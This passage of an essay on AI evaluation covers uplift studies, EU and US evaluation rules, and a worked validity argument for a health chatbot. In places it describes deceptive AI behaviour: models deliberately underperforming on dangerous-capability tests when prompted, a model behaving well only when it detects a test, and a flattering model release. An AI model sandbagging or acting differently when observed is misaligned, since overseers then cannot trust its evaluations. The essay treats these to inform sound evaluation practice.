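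One response is to write harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer measurements of abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise reports that six models, including the two that lead the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Because models still fail such tasks, the results can help rule out some abilities. However, people have to judge the work, which is slow and introduces disagreements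 that an automatic test avoids.

Evaluators can also measure what people achieve with different models. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of task has no maximum score, so it doesn't saturate the way a fixed set of questions does, but it covers only a small part of AI research.

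*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection used as one input in assessing the biological risk of releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory task, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison was designed to show whether Beam would add to the risk from models already available, so if Kimi K3 already gave dangerous help, Beam could match it and still be dangerous.

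To assess how well models can do AI research, evaluators now rely partly on information from inside the companies. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it concluded that the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one test, in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

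METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more of the company's internal data. Newsroom America reports that the assessment found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Such evidence addresses the real question more directly than any benchmark, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

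Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends on the overall pace of progress rather than on a benchmark score. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets the threshold if the company observes or expects that AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued on 6 November that the company had already met it. Including expectations makes a developer less likely to notice an ability too late, but it also makes the decision depend more on the developer's judgement.

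Laboratory trials give more direct evidence, but they are slow. Four new leading models came out while the trial by Hong and colleagues was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's post compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. The post proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run for each release. It also urges companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

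This approach leaves some risk between trials. If a later trial shows more uplift than expected, a company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so it would need stronger evidence before releasing them.

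## What evidence should stand behind a score used to release a model

EU law now requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but largely leaves developers to show that a score supports a claim of safety. To show this, a developer needs a definition of safety, a fair sample of tasks, a scorer that people have checked and, for most products, a trial with users.

### What the rules require in December 2026

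The EU AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can judge using "indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. This amounts to asking for predictive validity, though a recital creates no duty by itself.

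Developers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that enforcement began in August 2026. However, the Commission had not yet requested official standards for these models. It instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

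A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* will then require suppliers to declare each system's accuracy and the metrics they used. A hospital will know which metric a claim of accuracy is based on, but it will still have to ask whether that metric reflects what its patients need.

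The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, is much more specific about evaluation. Companies that sign it promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They also promise to match the effort a real attacker would make and to give evaluators enough time, typically at least 20 business days. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation.

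The three qualities the Code requires do not include construct validity. A test of how a model responds to harmful requests could have all three and still fail to distinguish good judgement from blanket refusal. The Code covers model developers but not companies that build products on their models, and its four specified risks do not include ordinary bad medical advice.

The Code gives developers a reason to want low scores. It waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and one condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment showing that such scores can be lowered deliberately. When prompted to underperform, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones.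 The Code limits this problem by also requiring a wide safety margin and no other reason to expect more risk.

American guidance is voluntary. The January 2026 draft from NIST covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and states that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In November 2026 NIST invited comments on a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government evaluation bodies, excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help readers work out what a refusal rate implies about safety.

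### The Joint Research Centre's review

In a study from the European Commission's research service, Eriksson and colleagues collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They object to the "disproportionate trust placed in benchmarks" and conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurance policymakers want. These are the researchers' views, not the Commission's official position.

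The review groups the problems under nine headings, which range from poor documentation and commercial pressure to unforeseen risks. In one medical example, a system seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when images showing drains were excluded. Another study found no benchmarks for the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to do.

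The researchers started from well-known critical papers and followed their citations, and generally left out papers that proposed new benchmarks. Their review is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are. They leave possible remedies for later work. The researchers want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy, though they do not think regulators necessarily need standard benchmarks.

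### A validity argument for a health chatbot

A company might want to claim that its model is safe to offer as a health chatbot, based on a benchmark of patients' messages and a language model that marks each answer as dangerous or acceptable. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much evidence each step might take.

The company must first define "safe" as an outcome people can observe. It might promise that adults with new symptoms who need emergency care will be at least as likely to seek it if they use the chatbot as if they use their usual sources of advice. The definition also needs a limit on unnecessary emergency visits, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would meet the first requirement. This definition leaves out children and people in a mental health crisis, so the company must either keep them from using the product or make a separate case that it is safe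 for them.

The test messages should resemble those that users will send, but with extra emergencies. If emergencies make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20. Even if the chatbot handles all 20 correctly, its failure rate in emergencies could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it handles 500 correctly, the limit falls to 0.6%. The company can then weight each kind of message by how common it is when calculating the overall score. The wording of the messages should vary too. If every brain haemorrhage in the test is described as "the worst headache of my life", the model may be recognising a phrase, as the X-ray system recognised drains.

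NIST has tested a statistical method that estimates how well a model would do on the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples. In a study of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, NIST found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can't correct for kinds of questions that the benchmark leaves out.

Doctors should then check the scorer. If it catches a share *c* of dangerous answers, wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable ones, and reports that a share *q* of all answers is dangerous, the true share is

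(*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If about 3% of answers are dangerous, a scorer that catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag only about 2% of all answers. The share of dangerous answers it catches is hard to estimate, because a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about nine dangerous ones. The company could also test the scorer on answers that doctors already know to be dangerous, provided that these resemble the model's real mistakes.

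Scores on the benchmark should also agree with other measures of the same thing, such as doctors' ratings of whole conversations and an emergency test written by another team. They should not merely follow scores on medical exams. As a more demanding check, the company could deliberately make one version of the model worse by instructing it to play down serious symptoms. If that version's score hardly fell, the benchmark would not be measuring safety as the company had defined it.

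None of this establishes what users will do with the answers, and in the randomised medical experiment described earlier, users did much worse than the models did alone. The company therefore needs to assign people at random to the chatbot or their usual sources, and compare what they decide to do. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *m*²

where *p* is the share of emergencies that both groups would miss and *m* is the largest acceptable difference between them. The two constants give an 80% chance of approving a chatbot that is as good as the usual sources, and a 2.5% chance of approving one that is worse by exactly *m*. If each person faces one emergency and would miss it 20% of the time, ruling out a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,000 people in each group. Ruling out 2 points takes about 6,300.

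Testing can start safely with volunteers who are given scripted symptoms. Patients at a clinic could then use the chatbot before they see a nurse, who would make the real decision without relying on it. This would test the chatbot on real symptoms with little danger.

A benchmark is still useful after such a trial, because the company will probably update its model many times and can't repeat the trial for every version. The benchmark's scores can help extend the trial's conclusion to a new version if they have tracked trial results across several earlier models. In the medical experiment, exam scores did not track users' results, so they could not be used this way.

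After release, the company should follow up a random sample of users, with their consent, to find out what they did and what medical condition they turned out to have. Complaints alone would miss people who were wrongly reassured and never learned of the mistake, or who were too ill to report it. The Code of Practice lists user feedback, incident forms and rewards for finding faults as possible monitoring methods. These methods can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't give a failure rate unless the company knows what share of failures people report.

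Finally, the company should decide in advance which results would defeat its claim. For example, the claim might fail if the trial can't rule out a 5-point difference, or if the follow-up finds more missed emergencies than the trial did. It could also fail for one group, such as people who write poor English, even if the average looks good. Without such limits, the company can explain away almost any bad result, particularly when it also has a favourable one, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

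### Eight recommendations and a worked example

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark designers, with eight recommendations that they apply to GSM8K.

| Recommendation | Fault it addresses | Their assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Nobody can say what the score means | Clear, but reading and reasoning need separate assessment |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Unrelated skills affect the score | Arithmetic errors can affect it |
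| Use representative items | Results don't extend to similar tasks | Diverse problems, but reworded versions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Old faults carry over | New problems, so this doesn't arise |
| Prepare for contamination | Models may remember answers | Needs secret items and a marker for detecting copies |
| Use statistics to compare models | Luck can look like a lead | Large sample and repeated runs |
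| Analyse errors | Failures may have unrelated causes | No analysis |
| Justify validity | Claims go beyond the evidence | Needs to explain how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

The experts based their recommendations on a reading of 445 benchmarks and did not test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict behaviour better. GSM8K shows that a benchmark can be useful without meeting all of them. Bean and colleagues don't expect designers to satisfy every item, but ask them to publish the completed checklist and explain what they skipped.

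### Proposals with measured effects

Evidence is better for some individual practices. The easiest is to report the prompts, the scorer and the scorer's instructions along with the score, including how the scorer treats "I don't know". This doesn't make the score more valid, but it lets readers see when two scores are not comparable. The experiment that swapped scorers showed how much the choice of scorer can matter. Reporting is often poor. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results.

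Auditing a benchmark's items before use can change scores substantially. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench roughly doubled GPT-4o's best score, but the company's later audit still found serious flaws in problems that had passed the screening. One round of checking is therefore not enough, and the problems that strong models fail are good candidates for another.

Private or regularly refreshed test sets make it harder for models to rely on remembered answers. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added to Codeforces, a programming contest site, before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those added later. Such an abrupt change strongly suggests memorisation, though the newer problems might have differed in other ways. NIST's testing programme also uses secret data, though PYMNTS reports that the programme will start with models that handle both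 images and text.

Benchmark prompts may also fail to resemble what people ask. Tests drawn from real usage, such as OpenAI's method of continuing users' past conversations, address this fault. The method works only for a company that already has users, and those users wrote their messages in response to an older model. They might reply differently to a new model that behaved differently.

Field trials have changed conclusions more than any other proposal here. In both the medical experiment and the laboratory trial with novices, the models helped people much less than test scores had suggested. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers benchmarks and studies of how much AI helps people, from design to documentation.

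Incident data can show whether earlier scores predicted harm. If five versions of a chatbot rank in the same order, from safest to least safe, by safety score and by incidents per million conversations, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120. But a company usually releases only the versions that score well, so the scores cover a narrow range and there is no incident data for the rejected versions. A weak correlation among released versions is therefore poor evidence that the test is useless. Changes in who uses the chatbot or how incidents are reported could also create a correlation when the test doesn't predict harm.

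*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a Commission series, proposes that regulators combine capability tests with safety benchmarks to decide which models need attention. This could identify a model whose behaviour is more dangerous than its abilities alone suggest. It would also make them rely more on safety benchmarks, which the study describes as still in development.

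### Cost and delay

Evidence of this kind takes money and time, as the laboratory trial with novices did. If a product is useful, its users lose something while they wait. A trial is worth running when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *T* × *B* + *C*

where *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the trial finds it, *H* is the harm it would do, *T* is the length of the delay in weeks, *B* is the product's benefit per week and *C* is the cost of the trial.

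If a serious fault has a 10% chance of existing and the trial would find it 80% of the time, the trial has an 8% chance of finding a fault. With an eight-week delay and a cost equal to two weeks' benefit, the trial is worthwhile only if the fault's harm would exceed 125 weeks' benefit. Few faults in a writing assistant would be that bad. But a health chatbot that may be no better than a search engine, as the models in the medical experiment seemed to be, could have almost no benefit per week, so patients would lose little from a delay.

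A company can reduce the downsides of delay by releasing a product to a small group and following them closely. The evidence required can also depend on what the company claims. If it claims only that its chatbot summarises leaflets accurately, it shouldn't need a trial with thousands of people. But the company might make that modest claim to regulators and a bolder one in its advertising.

### Secret tests and checklists as targets

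Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also hides its mistakes. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench's faulty problems because the benchmark was public. One compromise is to keep current items secret, let independent auditors inspect them, and publish them after they are retired.

The Code of Practice takes a smaller step by requiring companies to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 30% of a test's items were broken, roughly the share in SWE-Bench Pro, five samples would include at least one broken item 83% of the time. If 10% were broken, the chance would be 41%. A reviewer would also have to recognise the fault. The Office can ask for more samples, but the Code does not require companies to publish them.

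A validity checklist could itself become a target. A company could write a plausible paragraph under each of the eight recommendations without changing its benchmark, and regulators might then check only that every paragraph was filled in.

Regulators can reduce this risk by giving most weight to evidence that could have come out badly. A company can always write a rationale for its choice of tasks, but it can't be sure of passing a trial with users, especially if outsiders run it and publish the result. Adding up the checklist into a validity score would increase the risk, because a company could make up for a missing trial with good documentation.

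### Models that recognise tests

A more radical objection is that no behavioural test can be enough for a model that recognises tests. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, its results will look the same as a safe model's, and more questions, better scorers and larger samples will not distinguish the two models.

The objection holds for faults that appear only when a model doesn't detect a test, but not for most of the failures that the health chatbot's company needs to find. A model that can't tell a migraine from a haemorrhage will make mistakes whether or not it detects a test, and a user who misunderstands the model's answer will make mistakes in either case.

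Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, though a more capable model may still do so. Monitoring after release avoids the artificial setting and can reveal bad behaviour that occurs only in real use, but if that behaviour is catastrophic, the evidence will come too late.

Evaluators can also look beyond behaviour. The European Commission's Code provides for access, where appropriate, to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. These sources could expose a fault that doesn't show in the model's answers. None is reliable enough to be the only evidence, because written reasoning can be incomplete and changes to internal activity can have side effects.

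A company can also limit the harm a model could do if the tests were wrong. The health chatbot could run alongside a simple program that displays the emergency number whenever a user mentions certain symptoms, whatever the model outputs. Engineers can test that program separately, and it can't detect a test and behave differently. Similarly, a company could require a person's approval before a model with access to dangerous tools takes certain actions. The case for release then depends less on the model's good behaviour and more on safeguards that testers can check directly.
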